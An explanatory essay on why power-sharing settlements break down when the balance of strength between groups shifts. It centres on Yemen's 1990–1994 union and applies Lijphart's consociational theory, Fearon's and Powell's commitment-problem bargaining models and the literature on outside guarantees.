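# Power-sharing settlements that broke down when the balance of strength shifted

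## What a power-sharing settlement is and how its shares are set

A power-sharing settlement is an agreement that guarantees rival groups a part in government through reserved offices, seats, vetoes or self-rule. Leaders usually sign one to end or prevent a war. Lebanon, Cyprus, Belgium and South Africa have all had one, but they are uncommon. The political scientist Donald Horowitz (2014) looked at 78 countries that had serious ethnic conflict between 1980 and 2010 in the regions he surveyed, and counted only about 20 that shared power across ethnic lines, by formal agreement or by habit. He excluded deals that the parties meant to be temporary and those that only gave a region self-rule.

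Negotiators fix the shares, or the rule for calculating them, at one point in time, but populations, votes, armies and revenues keep changing. Yemen had a settlement of this kind for four years, and most of the difficulties arose there.

### Yemen, 1990–1994

Yemen was two states until 1990. President Ali Abdullah Salih and his General People's Congress (GPC) ruled the north. Ali Salim al-Baid led the Yemen Socialist Party (YSP), which ruled the Marxist south from Aden. The south was nearly bankrupt after losing Soviet aid, and similar governments were falling across Europe. The two leaderships agreed in April 1990 to merge, and did so on 22 May. Their agreement, reproduced in the peace-agreement database PA-X (1990), provides for a single legislature, executive and judiciary, with a five-member Presidential Council for an interim period. That period was to last thirty months.

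In Yemen, northerners outnumbered southerners by about four to one, yet the two sides split the offices almost evenly. According to the journalist Brian Whitaker's *The Birth of Modern Yemen*, each side took 17 of the 34 cabinet posts. The north had three seats on the Presidential Council and the south two, with Salih as president and al-Baid as vice-president. The transitional parliament combined the 159 members of the old northern assembly with the 111 members of the southern one and added 31 appointees, mostly southerners. Each side also kept its own army.

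The south would keep its extra seats only until the first election, because the new constitution required constituencies with equal electorates, give or take 5 percent. That would cut the south's seats to the level of its population. Yemenis voted on 27 April 1993. According to the official figures in Al-Bab's *Yemen 1993 parliamentary election*, the six southern provinces had 1,177,213 of the country's 6,282,939 eligible voters and 56 of its 301 seats. The YSP won 41 of the southern seats and 15 in the north, for a total of 56, though MERIP's *Elections and Mass Politics in Yemen* (1993) puts its total at 57. The GPC won 123, and Islah, a new northern party of tribal leaders and Islamists, won 62.

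| | Transition, 1990–1993 | After the 1993 election |
|---|---|---|
| The south's part of the country | about 20% of the population | 18.7% of eligible voters |
| Parliament | 111 of 301 southern (37%), plus most of the appointees | YSP 56 of 301 (19%) |
| Cabinet | YSP 17 of 34 (50%) | YSP 9 of 29 (31%) |
| Presidential Council | YSP 2 of 5 (40%) | YSP 2 of 5 (40%) |

The YSP had dropped from equal partner to less than a third of the cabinet, though sources differ on the exact count. Whitaker counts nine Socialists among the 29 ministers whom Salih first named. Islah then complained that it had too few posts and got two more, which left the Socialists with nine of 31. MERIP counts eight of 30.

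In August 1993 al-Baid flew to Aden and refused to resume his duties in the capital, Sana'a. Other YSP ministers and civil servants followed him, and the southern army began recruiting and buying weapons. PA-X's *Yemeni Civil Wars* dates the outbreak of heavy fighting to April 1994. Al-Baid declared the south's secession on 21 May. His new state won no international recognition and collapsed in July. Salih then governed in a coalition that excluded the leading southern party.

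Lost seats do not fully explain the war. Gunmen and bombers had been attacking YSP figures since 1992, the two leaders distrusted each other, and some Gulf governments encouraged separation. The separate armies mattered most. In May 1990 the two governments postponed deciding how to merge them, and MERIP's *From Ballot Box to Battlefield* (1994) observes that the 1993 election did not settle the question either. Both sides therefore entered the dispute over offices with their own troops.

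### Lijphart's four elements

The standard model of power-sharing comes from the political scientist Arend Lijphart. He first called it consociation, a word he took from the German theorist Althusius, who had used the Latin form in 1603, and later adopted "power-sharing" as a plainer synonym. In his prize lecture *Consensus and Consensus Democracy*, Lijphart (1998) named four features shared by all the systems he had studied. Yemen's union had only some of them.

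The best-known feature of power sharing is the grand coalition, a government that includes representatives of every important rival group, as Yemen's did. Group autonomy means that each community runs its own affairs as far as possible, such as through a federal region or its own schools. Yemen's merger created a unitary state with no formal group autonomy, but in practice north and south each kept their old laws and their own military command.

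Proportionality means that seats and public appointments follow the size of the groups. Yemen's transition departed from this on purpose, in the south's favour.

Lijphart's remaining element is the minority veto, a formal or informal power to block decisions on the most vital matters. Yemen's constitution gave the south no formal veto, and the north could outvote it on the Presidential Council by three to two. But amending the constitution took three-quarters of parliament, or 226 votes out of 301, so any 76 members could stop an amendment. The 111 southern deputies of the transitional parliament could therefore block one on their own. The YSP lost this informal veto in 1993, when its 56 deputies were twenty short and would have had to find allies among the independents.

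A group's proportional share of power shrinks as the group shrinks relative to the population, but its veto does not weaken. A community with 10 percent of the population and a veto can block as much as one with 40 percent. A settlement that contains both proportional shares and vetoes therefore adjusts only partly to population change.

Lijphart notes that Colombian politicians agreed to share power in 1958 knowing nothing of the Dutch settlement of 1917 or the Lebanese one of 1943. He thought that South Africa's 1994 agreement was the only one on his list modeled on an earlier settlement. He concluded that power-sharing is the rational choice for leaders who face civil strife. That may well explain why leaders sign, but it is less helpful in explaining why their successors would keep to the terms in different circumstances.

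Many power-sharing arrangements have fewer than four of these features. In *What Do We Know about Power Sharing after 50 Years?*, Farag, Jung and colleagues (2022) reviewed 373 articles and chose a looser definition from the political scientist Brendan O'Leary, which covers any set of arrangements that prevents a single agent or organised group from holding all critical power, even temporarily. Yemen's union and a balance of seats in one chamber of a legislature both qualify under that definition.

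### Writing the shares down

Negotiators can set shares by a fixed quota or a self-adjusting rule. A fixed quota reserves seats or posts for a named group, whatever its later size or vote. Bosnia and Herzegovina's three-member presidency, for example, has one place each for a Bosniak, a Serb and a Croat (discussed in Bochsler and Juon, 2021, *Power-sharing and the quality of democracy*). A self-adjusting rule recalculates the shares after each new election or census. Scholars call systems of fixed quotas "corporate" and systems that leave the shares to the voters "liberal". Lijphart accepted either type for cabinets. *Constitutional Design for Divided Societies* (Lijphart, 2004) advises prescribing the sharing of ministries "in ethnic or partisan terms", and a party's share can follow its vote.

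Suppose two groups of equal size divide a cabinet of twenty posts, and one of them later grows to 60 percent of the electorate. Under a fixed quota, the split stays at ten and ten. The larger group now has two posts fewer than its numbers would give it, and it can get them only if the other side agrees to give them up. Under a self-adjusting rule, the split becomes twelve and eight at the next election without anyone's consent. The shift therefore disadvantages the rising party, the side whose strength is growing relative to the other, under a fixed quota, and the declining party under a self-adjusting rule. Each side has reason to prefer the rule that would favor it if strength shifts as it expects.

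Real arrangements often mix the two. Iraq, for example, has a fixed quota kept by custom. Its law sets no quotas in parliament or government, but by an unwritten understanding the president is a Kurd, the prime minister a Shiite and the speaker a Sunni, as Farag and colleagues note.

A formula can also fix part of a group's share through its choice of what to count. After the 1993 election, the YSP and the GPC agreed in principle on an upper house for Yemen, though the plan was never carried out. Two-thirds of the members would have been elected in equal numbers from each province, and the president and vice-president would have appointed the rest. Six of the 18 provinces were southern, so less than a fifth of the voters would have chosen a third of the elected members. Whitaker calculated that if the YSP won seven provinces, it would hold seven-eighteenths of the elected two-thirds, or about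 26 percent of the house. Half of the appointed third would add another 17 percent, giving the party some 43 percent of the upper house on the same votes that had given it 19 percent of the lower one. Elections would still have decided which party won each province, but the south's overall weight would have stayed the same however its population changed.

Yemen's original bargain also mixed the two methods, using a near-equal split during the transition and then equal constituencies. Whitaker thinks the GPC could be generous in 1990 because it knew the split would probably not outlast the transition. The YSP had no assurance about its position afterwards. Political scientists call this difficulty a commitment problem, in which one side cannot credibly promise to keep a deal once it is stronger.

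### Share, numbers and strength

Accounts of failed settlements often describe a shift in "the balance" between the groups. The phrase can refer to a group's share of power, its share of the population, or its strength, meaning what the group could gain by refusing the settlement. Strength depends partly on numbers and votes, but also on arms, money and foreign backing. Any of the three can change without the others changing.

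In Yemen, the YSP's share of parliament and cabinet changed because the method of allotting seats changed. The south's share of the population stayed at about a fifth between 1990 and 1993, as everyone involved knew. In the autumn of 1993 the party held 19 percent of parliament, about 30 percent of the cabinet and 40 percent of the Presidential Council. The GPC had given up one of its three council seats so that Islah could join and the YSP could keep both of its seats. Al-Baid was re-elected to the council but did not come to Sana'a to take the oath, so the number of YSP seats on the council was apparently not his concern.

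A group's shares of the population, the electorate and the seats can all differ. In 1993 the YSP won 413,984 votes and Islah 382,545, but Islah won six more seats. A community with a high birth rate gains people at once but voters only a generation later, and it may never gain a matching share of the country's wealth or officer corps. Under a fixed quota, the community can grow for decades without any change in how posts are divided.

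Strength is the hardest to observe, and in Yemen the signs conflicted. The south was declining in votes and offices, but its leaders thought it was gaining money and friends. The election had shown how little support the YSP had in the north, and Salih now had another possible partner in Islah. Yet southern leaders had grown more confident since 1990. They had survived the loss of Soviet money, oil companies had found oil in the south, and relations with the Gulf states were improving. Whitaker reports that some people calculated that the south had a third of united Yemen's oil for a fifth of its people and would do better alone. He believes this returning confidence encouraged the YSP to reconsider what unity was worth.

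The war settled the point against the south, partly because "the south" was not a single force. *National unity and democracy in Yemen* (Whitaker 1995) places many of the southerners who had lost a violent split inside the YSP in 1986 on the northern side in 1994. Even with a census of a group's members, nobody can be sure before a war how many of them will fight, or for which side.

### How settlements end

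A settlement breaks down when war, a coup or secession ends it in practice. It also breaks down when one group leaves the joint institutions but stays in the country, or when one side takes control of the real decisions while keeping the offices and titles in place. If the groups agree to revise the terms and continue governing together, the settlement has not broken down.

Some cases are hard to classify. A walkout counts as breakdown only if joint government stops. Al-Baid first left Sana'a in 1992 and issued demands from the south, but he returned that November and the coalition continued. After he left a second time, the cabinet could not meet and ministries in the north and south stopped communicating. A party can also stay out from the start, as a major opposition party in Fiji did when it declined the cabinet posts the constitution reserved for it, leaving the quota in law but unfilled.

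Takeover and agreed revision can be just as hard to tell apart. Before and after the 1993 election, the GPC and the YSP discussed merging into one party. The merger would have been voluntary and would have guaranteed some YSP leaders a long-term place in government, but the YSP would have permanently lost its separate identity and its hold on the southern army and civil service. Observers would have recorded the merger as an agreed revision in 1993 but might have called it a takeover ten years later.

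By this measure the breakdown came with the walkout in autumn 1993, months before the first battle. War, secession and a one-sided government then followed in quick succession. The YSP's loss of seats in April 1993 was not a breakdown, because the party had accepted the electoral rule three years before.

Yemen's near-equal split lasted three years, too short a time for either population to outgrow its share. Other settlements have kept their shares fixed for decades while one community gained people, votes, money or arms relative to the other. The question is whether fixed shares can last when one side keeps gaining strength and, if they can, what keeps them in place.

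## The view that shares must follow strength

One view is that fixed shares last only while they stay fairly close to what each side could get by fighting. When a group's strength outgrows its share, the group demands more, and the other side must concede or risk war. The argument comes from the study of wars between states. It carries over to power-sharing because rival states have no authority strong enough to hold them to a deal, and rival groups in a weak country often have none either.

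### Why there is usually a deal to be had

The political scientist James Fearon began *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) with a puzzle. War kills people and destroys property, leaving less to divide, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever the war decides. Robert Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, likens this to an old paradox about strikes, which cost employers and workers money before the two sides agree to terms they could have reached at the start.

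Some wars start because leaders act foolishly or don't suffer the consequences themselves. Fearon asked why sensible leaders would also fight, and gave two main reasons. They may misjudge each other, because each side has reason to hide or exaggerate what it knows about its own strength. Or they may agree on each side's chances of winning and still fight because of a commitment problem, like the one the YSP faced in 1990. The argument that shares must follow strength is based on the commitment problem.

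Suppose two groups are dividing everything that control of the government brings, and call the total 1. A war destroys a fifth of this and gives the rest to the winner. If each group has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth half of 0.8, or 0.4, to each. Any split between 40:60 and 60:40 leaves both at least as well off as a war would. More generally, if the rising group wins with probability p, it will insist on at least 0.8p, and the declining group will concede at most 0.8p + 0.2. The range of acceptable splits is always 0.2 wide, the amount that a war would destroy.

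A 50:50 settlement can therefore survive some change in strength. The rising party has no reason to fight until 0.8p passes 0.5, which happens at p = 0.625. The declining party, whose chance is 1 − p, has no reason to fight while p is above 0.375. Between those figures an equal split is self-enforcing, meaning each side keeps to it out of self-interest, without an outside enforcer.

The more a war would destroy, the wider that band is, so shares have to follow strength closely only where a war would destroy little. If war destroyed a twentieth of what was being divided, an equal split would hold only while each side's chance of winning was between about 0.47 and 0.53. If it destroyed half, even a side certain to win would get no more than the settlement already gave it, so the split would hold whatever the odds.

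Some things groups fight over, such as a single presidency, are hard to divide. Fearon doubts that this explains many wars, since the sides can trade other things for the office, take turns in it or draw lots. He notes that Mafia families apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that two groups could draw lots for the presidency at the same odds that a war would give them, and both would be better off because they would avoid the destruction. But the loser of the draw could still fight, so the problem is again that the sides cannot commit to accepting the result.

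### What happens when strength shifts

The groups now divide a stake of 1 in each of two rounds, and their relative strength changes between the rounds. If they fight in round one, the winner keeps the stakes of both rounds less a fifth, or 1.6. If they fight in round two instead, only that round's stake remains, and the winner gets 0.8.

In a moderate shift, the rising party's chance of winning goes from 0.5 to 0.7. The groups split round one equally. In round two, a war would be worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to the rising party, more than the 0.5 it would get from a fixed quota, so the quota fails. A revised split of 56:44 prevents war. The rising party gets as much as it could expect from fighting, and the declining party gets 0.44 instead of the 0.24 it could expect from a war. The declining party would not gain by fighting early either, because an early war would be worth 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 to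 it, while two peaceful rounds bring it 0.94.

This assumes that the rising party is content with 0.56. It could demand as much as 0.76, which would leave the declining party with 0.74 over the two rounds, less than the 0.8 from an early war. The declining party would then want at least 0.56 in round one to make up for its smaller share later, and the rising party could easily give it that much. Yemen's bargain, which was generous to the south at first, was somewhat like this.

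Suppose instead that the rising party's chance of winning a war goes from 0.1 in round one to 0.9 in round two. Fighting in round one is worth 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44 to the declining party. Under peace, it can get at most the whole of round one, worth 1, plus whatever the rising party leaves it in round two. By then the rising party could expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from a war and will not accept less, so at most 0.28 remains. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.28 to the declining party, so it attacks immediately.

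Yet there are divisions that both would prefer to this war. If the declining party took all of round one and half of round two, it would have 1.5 and the rising party 0.5, against 1.44 and 0.16 from fighting. But the rising party would have to accept 0.5 in round two when it could get 0.72 by force. It may promise to do so and mean it, but the declining party has no reason to rely on the promise. Fearon points out that the declining party, for its part, cannot credibly threaten to fight in round two rather than accept harsher terms. If it could, its bargaining position would not worsen and it would have no need to attack now.

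The speed of a shift matters as well as its size. Suppose the same rise from 0.1 to 0.9 takes three rounds, passing through 0.5. An immediate war is then worth 0.9 × 2.4 = 2.16 to the declining party. In peace it can have all of round one, 0.92 of round two and 0.28 of round three, or 2.20 in total, so it narrowly prefers to wait. The rising party accepts only 0.08 in round two because it expects 0.72 in round three, and the total of 0.80 equals what it could get by fighting in round two. If the rising party's chance of winning had jumped to 0.9 in round two and stayed there, the declining party would have fought.

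| Rising party's chance of winning, round by round | Value of immediate war to the declining party | Most it can get from peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.7 | 0.80 | 1.44 | Peace, if the shares change |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 1.44 | 1.28 | War in round one |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 2.16 | 2.20 | Peace, if the shares change |
| 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.16 | 1.56 | War in round one |

Powell's general condition for this kind of war is that the shift in strength from one round to the next exceeds the surplus that peace preserves. For groups that will go on dividing power indefinitely and care about the future almost as much as the present, fighting now gives the declining party an average of 0.8(1 − p) a round. Once strength has shifted by s, peace gives it at most 1 − 0.8(p + s) a round. Fighting is better for it when 0.8s is greater than 0.2, that is, when the shift exceeds 0.25. The declining party can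 tolerate larger shifts in the two-round examples because a generous first round is half of the total, whereas one generous round counts for very little over an indefinite future.

In these examples, the declining party attacks because it fears the terms it will have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion. No party misjudges the odds or is unusually greedy. Fearon illustrates this with 1914, when German leaders saw Russia's army growing and expected a stronger Russia to push harder in the Balkans, at Austria-Hungary's expense. Russian leaders might have wished to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this made German leaders much more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the war by itself.

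### From states to groups

Fearon applied the argument to conflicts within states in a 1998 chapter on the spread of ethnic conflict. The majority in a new state may promise the minority fair treatment, but the promise has to hold after the majority has built up an army and a police force. The minority may therefore fight to secede while the state is still weak, even though both sides would prefer a lasting guarantee. Lake and Rothchild, in *Containing Fear*, also trace ethnic war to groups' fears about their future and count the lack of credible commitments among the causes.

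The length of civil wars gives this account some support. Powell cites figures showing that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. After that much fighting, each side should know the other's strength fairly well, so misjudgement is a weak explanation for why the wars continue. Wucherpfennig's *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* finds that governments share power strategically, in anticipation of conflict, which is evidence that threats also shape the original shares.

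If the argument is right, population growth alone should rarely destroy a settlement. A community whose share of the population grows by a few percentage points a decade changes its odds of winning a war slowly, so leaders have time to revise the shares. Sudden shifts are more likely when a foreign patron withdraws, one side disarms or an army changes hands. A self-adjusting rule can keep up with gradual change, but it does not help when one side's chance of winning jumps from 0.1 to 0.9, because the declining party can see in advance how little the rule will leave it.

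The timing of a breakdown should also depend on how the settlement sets its shares. Under a fixed quota, the rising party has reason to break the settlement after it has grown strong. If the shares are about to move sharply against the declining party, that party has reason to act beforehand, while it can still win.

### When a share is itself a source of strength

In the examples above, strength changes for reasons unrelated to the bargain, but in practice a share of government also adds to a group's strength. A group that gains the interior ministry, or the right to draw constituencies, can use it to get more in the next bargain. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, worked through this problem for states dividing territory. He suggested that it also arises when ethnic groups share power in an unstable democracy, or when parties negotiate an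 electoral system.

In Fearon's model, the weaker side makes concessions even though each one invites another, provided that small concessions change the odds of winning a war only slightly. The other side asks for a little, the weaker side decides that so little is not worth a war, and the process repeats. Fearon calls this "salami tactics", after Thomas Schelling. If small gains bring large advantages in strength, a side that starts well behind loses nearly everything without a war, but if the advantages are small, the concessions taper off near an equal division. A power-sharing settlement can therefore break down peacefully, because one side may end up making all the real decisions.

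War becomes likely when a single concession would abruptly change the odds of winning. Ceding a mountain pass or the far bank of a river can have this effect. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland to the Soviet Union, and the Winter War followed. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons the Finns refused was that they did not trust Stalin to stop there.

Political institutions have thresholds of this kind too. A party that fell from 77 seats to 75 in Yemen's parliament would have lost the power to block constitutional amendments on its own, a far greater loss than falling from 100 to 98. In Barry Weingast's account of the antebellum United States, the balance of Senate seats had a similar importance. Powell adds that the size of the jump needed for war depends on who sets the terms. Even a small jump can lead to war if the side demanding concessions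 sets them, but if the side making concessions does, the jump must exceed 0.25 when war destroys a fifth.

The rising party could also try to prevent a war by giving up some of its strength. In the model in Chadefaux's *Bargaining over power* (2011), two sides that can freely trade the sources of their power never fight, however large the expected shift. One such deal, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, limited the fleets of five powers, including the fast-growing American navy, and involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones.

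Groups inside a country can trade some sources of strength, for instance by merging their armies or dividing the officer corps, but they cannot trade birth rates. Chadefaux also doubts that a rising power such as China would slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. Assets that cannot be divided are also hard to trade. If the rising party gives up too little, the declining party still has reason to attack, and if it gives up too much, the rising party becomes vulnerable instead. Merging Yemen's armies in 1990 might have carried that risk for the south, which would have lost its means of resisting if the north later outvoted it.

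### Whether leaders reason this way

Some leaders have weighed fighting now against fighting later, though not by formal calculation. In February 1904 Japan's chief of staff put the chances of beating Russia at fifty-fifty, provided that the attack began immediately. Hitler told a conference in November 1937 that Germany's relative strength would peak between 1943 and 1945, and that he would act by then at the latest. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might oblige the United States to consider starting a war at the most favourable moment. These men could draw on the general staffs of large states, whereas a militia commander or party boss may have much less information.

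The argument requires only that leaders notice they are getting weaker and compare their prospects now with their prospects later, even if they can't calculate precise odds. In a footnote, Fearon credits the political scientist Harrison Wagner with the idea that people may think in thresholds, believing that they have a chance with what they now hold but would surely lose a war if they conceded any more. Such leaders would treat a small loss near the threshold as a sudden collapse in their chances, so this cruder reasoning could make war more likely.

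Other evidence fits the model of calculating leaders less well. If leaders reasoned this way, a rival's refusal to back down should sometimes persuade them that the rival is stronger than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis.

### Factions, beliefs and outside powers

The basic model treats each group as one person, but Powell shows that leaders with rivals on their own side may choose war even when peace would be better for their group. Suppose the faction that runs a group takes 80 percent of whatever the group gets, and a rival faction takes the rest. The ruling faction has an even chance of losing control in peacetime but would be sure to keep it after a victory. With even odds of winning, a war is worth 0.4 to the group as a whole and 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 to the ruling faction. The best peace offer the other group would make is 0.6. The ruling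 faction would get either 80 or 20 percent of that, which averages 0.30. This is less than the 0.32 it expects from war, so it chooses war.

The sides may also disagree about the odds. If each believes it has a 0.7 chance of winning, each wants a share of at least 0.56, and no split can give both that much. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan and conceded little, while the Japanese, who had much better intelligence, rated their chances as even. According to Fearon, the Japanese could not correct the Russians' mistake, because the Russians would not have believed bare assurances, and details would have revealed the plan of attack. Overconfidence may have mattered in Yemen too, where southern leaders grew bolder as their party lost seats.

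The view is hard to test because strength is uncertain. If a settlement survives a large change in population, defenders of the view can say that strength had not shifted, and if the settlement collapses, they can say that strength had shifted. Testing the view therefore requires measuring strength before the outcome. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, objects that the conditions Fearon identified are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

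The two-sided model also omits outside powers. A foreign patron can change the odds quickly by sending or withdrawing arms, and Chadefaux finds that adding a third player can cause bargaining to fail. But an outsider can also provide the missing enforcement. In the example where the odds swing from 0.1 to 0.9, the rising party would gain 0.22 by fighting in round two rather than accepting an equal split. If a foreign state could be relied on to impose a larger penalty for fighting, the declining party could expect its 1.5 from peace and would have no reason to attack.

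## The view that good rules and outside guarantees can hold

Other scholars accept that rivals cannot simply trust each other's promises, but think that well-chosen rules can make cooperation worthwhile and that guarantees can protect a group whose partner grows stronger. If they are right, each side's share of power need not closely match its strength, and a breakdown usually means that part of the settlement was badly designed or missing.

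### Leaders who can see the danger

Lijphart's case rests more on leaders than on their followers. Even when communities distrust each other deeply, their leaders can see where a fight would end and agree to prevent it. Most of the agreements he lists came at times of great tension or violence. He also cites Arthur Lewis, an economist from St Lucia who advised West African governments between 1953 and 1965 and saw democracy break down there. Lewis concluded that these divided countries needed broad coalitions, proportional elections and autonomy for ethnic groups. He mentioned no existing example and apparently knew of none. Lijphart takes this as evidence that the logic is compelling enough for people to discover it on their own.

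Leaders also need a reason to keep cooperating after the crisis has passed. Suppose two communities have 52 and 48 percent of the vote. If the winner takes the whole government, the first community loses all its power after a swing of three points. If cabinet posts follow votes, it loses about one post in thirty. Sudden losses give a declining party reason to fight, and proportional rules make losses at the polls gradual. A veto also helps, because the larger side gains nothing by outvoting its partner on a vital matter and has to bargain instead.

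Lijphart suggests that power-sharing institutions can eventually produce the minimum agreement a democracy needs, even where the political culture initially lacked it. If so, a settlement would become easier to keep over time, although a steady shift in the balance of strength should have the opposite effect when the settlement's terms are fixed.

Lijphart never claimed that rules were enough by themselves, and his theory gives the balance between groups a part in the outcome. *Classical Consociational Theory and Recent Consociational Performance* (2019) traces the original theory to four western European cases and notes that it made success depend on leaders' willingness and ability to cooperate. The theory also listed several conditions that helped, including a tradition of accommodation and a "multiple balance of power", meaning several groups of which none can dominate. If four groups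 have 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent of the population, one of them can grow to 40 percent and still need partners, but if there are only two groups, growth from 48 to 52 percent changes which one has the majority.

### Letting voters choose the groups

The political scientists John McGarry and Brendan O'Leary defend consociation but object to fixed quotas. They argue that a settlement should reward whatever identities voters choose to support at elections, whether ethnic, religious or neither. Their "liberal" consociation still has a joint government, autonomy and protection for minorities, but a party that cuts across ethnic or religious divisions can also win a share of power.

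Fixed quotas also shut people out. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Bosnia's constitution discriminated against people outside the three groups that share its presidency.

Allison McCulloch, a political scientist who compares fixed and liberal designs, notes that negotiators usually write these settlements when group identities are most divisive. A frightened group is unlikely to accept less than a guaranteed share, so the liberal rules, which would cope best with later change, are the hardest to get adopted.

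Even defenders of power-sharing disagree about whether liberal rules are preferable to fixed quotas. In *The False Promise of Liberal Consociations*, Matthijs Bogaards (2026) argues that scholars have overstated the advantages of liberal rules and exaggerated the faults of fixed quotas. He calls for more systematic research on the effects of each.

A different party system might make the choice less important. Uppsala University's *Why Some Power-Sharing Governments Sustain Peace* (2026) summarises a dissertation on "associational coalitions", in which most parties are multi-ethnic and settle disagreements between communities internally. With such parties, one community can grow without strengthening one party at another's expense. But these coalitions arise where cross-ethnic parties already exist, and negotiators ending an ethnic war seldom have such parties to work with.

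### Getting through disarmament

Barbara Walter, a political scientist who studies how civil wars end, argues that the main danger comes in the months after the signing. According to her *Committing to Peace* (2002), enemies in civil wars often start talks and even settle the issues they were fighting over. They then have to give up their armies and territory, which leaves them less able to survive a surprise attack or enforce the rest of the deal. Almost half of the comprehensive agreements signed in the wars she studied were never carried out.

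This is a commitment problem like Fearon's, except that the settlement itself causes the shift in strength. Suppose two equally strong groups agree to divide a stake of 1 equally, and a war would again destroy a fifth of it. Suppose also that if only one group disarms, the other's chance of winning rises to 0.9. If neither disarms, the war resumes on even terms.

| | Group B disarms | Group B stays armed |
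|---|---|---|
| Group A disarms | A 0.50, B 0.50 | A 0.08, B 0.72 |
| Group A stays armed | A 0.72, B 0.08 | A 0.40, B 0.40 |

A and B are each better off keeping their weapons, whatever the other does. Both therefore stay armed and get 0.40, although both would prefer the 0.50 they would get if both disarmed.

A guarantor is an outside state or body that promises to uphold the settlement. It can change these figures even if it could not defeat either army. If its troops could limit a cheating group's chance of winning to 0.6, an attack would be worth only 0.48, less than the 0.50 from keeping the deal. Each group would then want to disarm if it expected the other to disarm too. Outside observers can help create that expectation by counting weapons and reporting what they find, so verification may matter as well as force.

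Walter thinks that the parties need political, military or territorial guarantees in the treaty as well as an outside guarantor, so that whoever wins control of the first postwar government cannot exclude the other side. She also considered rival explanations, such as the cost of the war, a military stalemate, how easily the stakes could be divided, and mediation. Several of these helped enemies start negotiating or reach a bargain, but she found that carrying out the bargain depended mainly on outside security guarantees and power-sharing pacts.

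Democratic institutions might enforce a settlement in place of an outside guarantor. Walter discusses the argument that voters punish leaders who break promises, which would have made Abraham Lincoln's signature on a peace agreement more credible than that of Nicaragua's dictator, Anastasio Somoza. The argument is weaker when the promise protects a minority, because if most voters belong to the side gaining strength, they may reward a leader for breaking it.

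The problem that Walter's outside guarantor solves should end once disarmament is complete. With one joint army, or two equally reduced ones, the sides are again about evenly matched and the guarantor can leave. But if one group has meanwhile become much stronger for other reasons, the guarantor's departure exposes the weaker side to the same danger as before. Walter's argument explains how a settlement can survive its first years. Whether it also explains survival through decades of unequal growth depends on the guarantees that remain in the treaty.

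### Guarantees that overlap

In *Institutionalizing Peace*, the political scientists Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie (2003) distinguish four areas in which former enemies can share or divide power. Political guarantees cover cabinet posts and seats, military guarantees give each side a place in the army or its command, territorial guarantees provide for regional self-rule, and economic guarantees divide revenue, land or other resources. In their later book *Crafting Peace*, they conclude that the strongest negotiated settlements cover all four.

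The guarantees are meant to reassure each side that it can lose one of them without losing everything. A group that is outvoted in cabinet still has officers in the army and a government in its own region. To dominate the group, its rival would have to overturn several arrangements, and the group would have warning of the later attempts from the first.

Some of these guarantees also change what each side could gain by fighting. In the earlier two-round example where the odds swung from 0.1 to 0.9, an immediate war was worth 1.44 to the declining party. If officers from both groups commanded the army, and this kept the rising party's later chance to 0.7, the declining party could get up to 1.44 from peace and would no longer gain by attacking. Shared revenue can help too. If both groups live off an oilfield that fighting would close, war destroys more of what they are dividing, so a wider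 range of shares is safe.

A share of the army's command restrains the army in a way that a cabinet seat does not, because it is itself a source of strength. Guarantees of this kind work by preventing one side from becoming strong enough to ignore the others. This makes the argument for rules and guarantees closer to the view that shares of power must follow strength than its supporters might like.

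Concessions can also show what a leader intends. Hoddie and Hartzell (2003), in *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements*, studied 16 agreements that shared or divided military power and found that peace was more likely to last when the parties fully carried out those terms. They attribute this to the sacrifices and risks that leaders accept. A government that takes former rebels into its officer corps gives up some of its war aims and risks a revolt by its own militants. A promise alone requires no such sacrifice, so an insincere leader can make one as easily as a sincere leader.

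Suppose that the anger of a leader's own militants lowers the leader's payoff by 0.05. A leader who is content with an equal split still gets 0.45, more than the 0.40 from returning to war. Another leader signs only to gain time and intends to govern alone. With rebel officers in the army, this leader would have only an even chance of winning a later attack, so the attack is worth 0.40 minus 0.05, or 0.35. That is less than the 0.40 from fighting now, so this leader refuses to admit the officers, and the other side can take the refusal as a warning.

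A signal of this kind is good evidence of a leader's intentions at the time, but weaker evidence of what a successor, or the same leader after twenty years of growth, will want. Fearon argues that a rising party's promise of restraint can fail even if the party was entirely sincere when it made the promise. A concession that is hard to make therefore solves the commitment problem only if it also leaves the weaker side with something it can use later. Letting rebel officers keep their commands meets this condition, but releasing prisoners does not.

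### The shortage of new agreements

If power-sharing settlements need outside help, there should be fewer of them when outsiders lose interest. In *The end of consociational power-sharing?*, John Nagle (2025) asks why so few successful new consociations have appeared in about fifteen years, although civil wars have multiplied and scholars have recommended power-sharing for Yemen, Ukraine and Syria. He attributes this to an unsupportive international context and the complexity of recent conflicts.

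Nagle's earlier essay *Is Power-Sharing Dead?* (2021) sets out both reasons more fully. Power-sharing spread after the Cold War, when the United States had no rival and was willing to press for such agreements. In Syria, by contrast, outside powers including Russia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Turkey backed different sides or pursued their own aims. Lakhdar Brahimi, the United Nations envoy who sought a pact between the government and the opposition, called his job "mission impossible". No pact was reached, and rebels overthrew the government in December 2024.

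The essay also argues that many recent wars do not divide a country into two or three clear communities. Nagle argues that sectarianism did not cause Syria's war, although the war came to be fought along sectarian lines. A pact among sects would have left out people with other kinds of grievances. McGarry and O'Leary's rules might suit such a country better because they avoid naming groups, but they depend on elections, and a well-armed militia with little voter support has little reason to accept the result.

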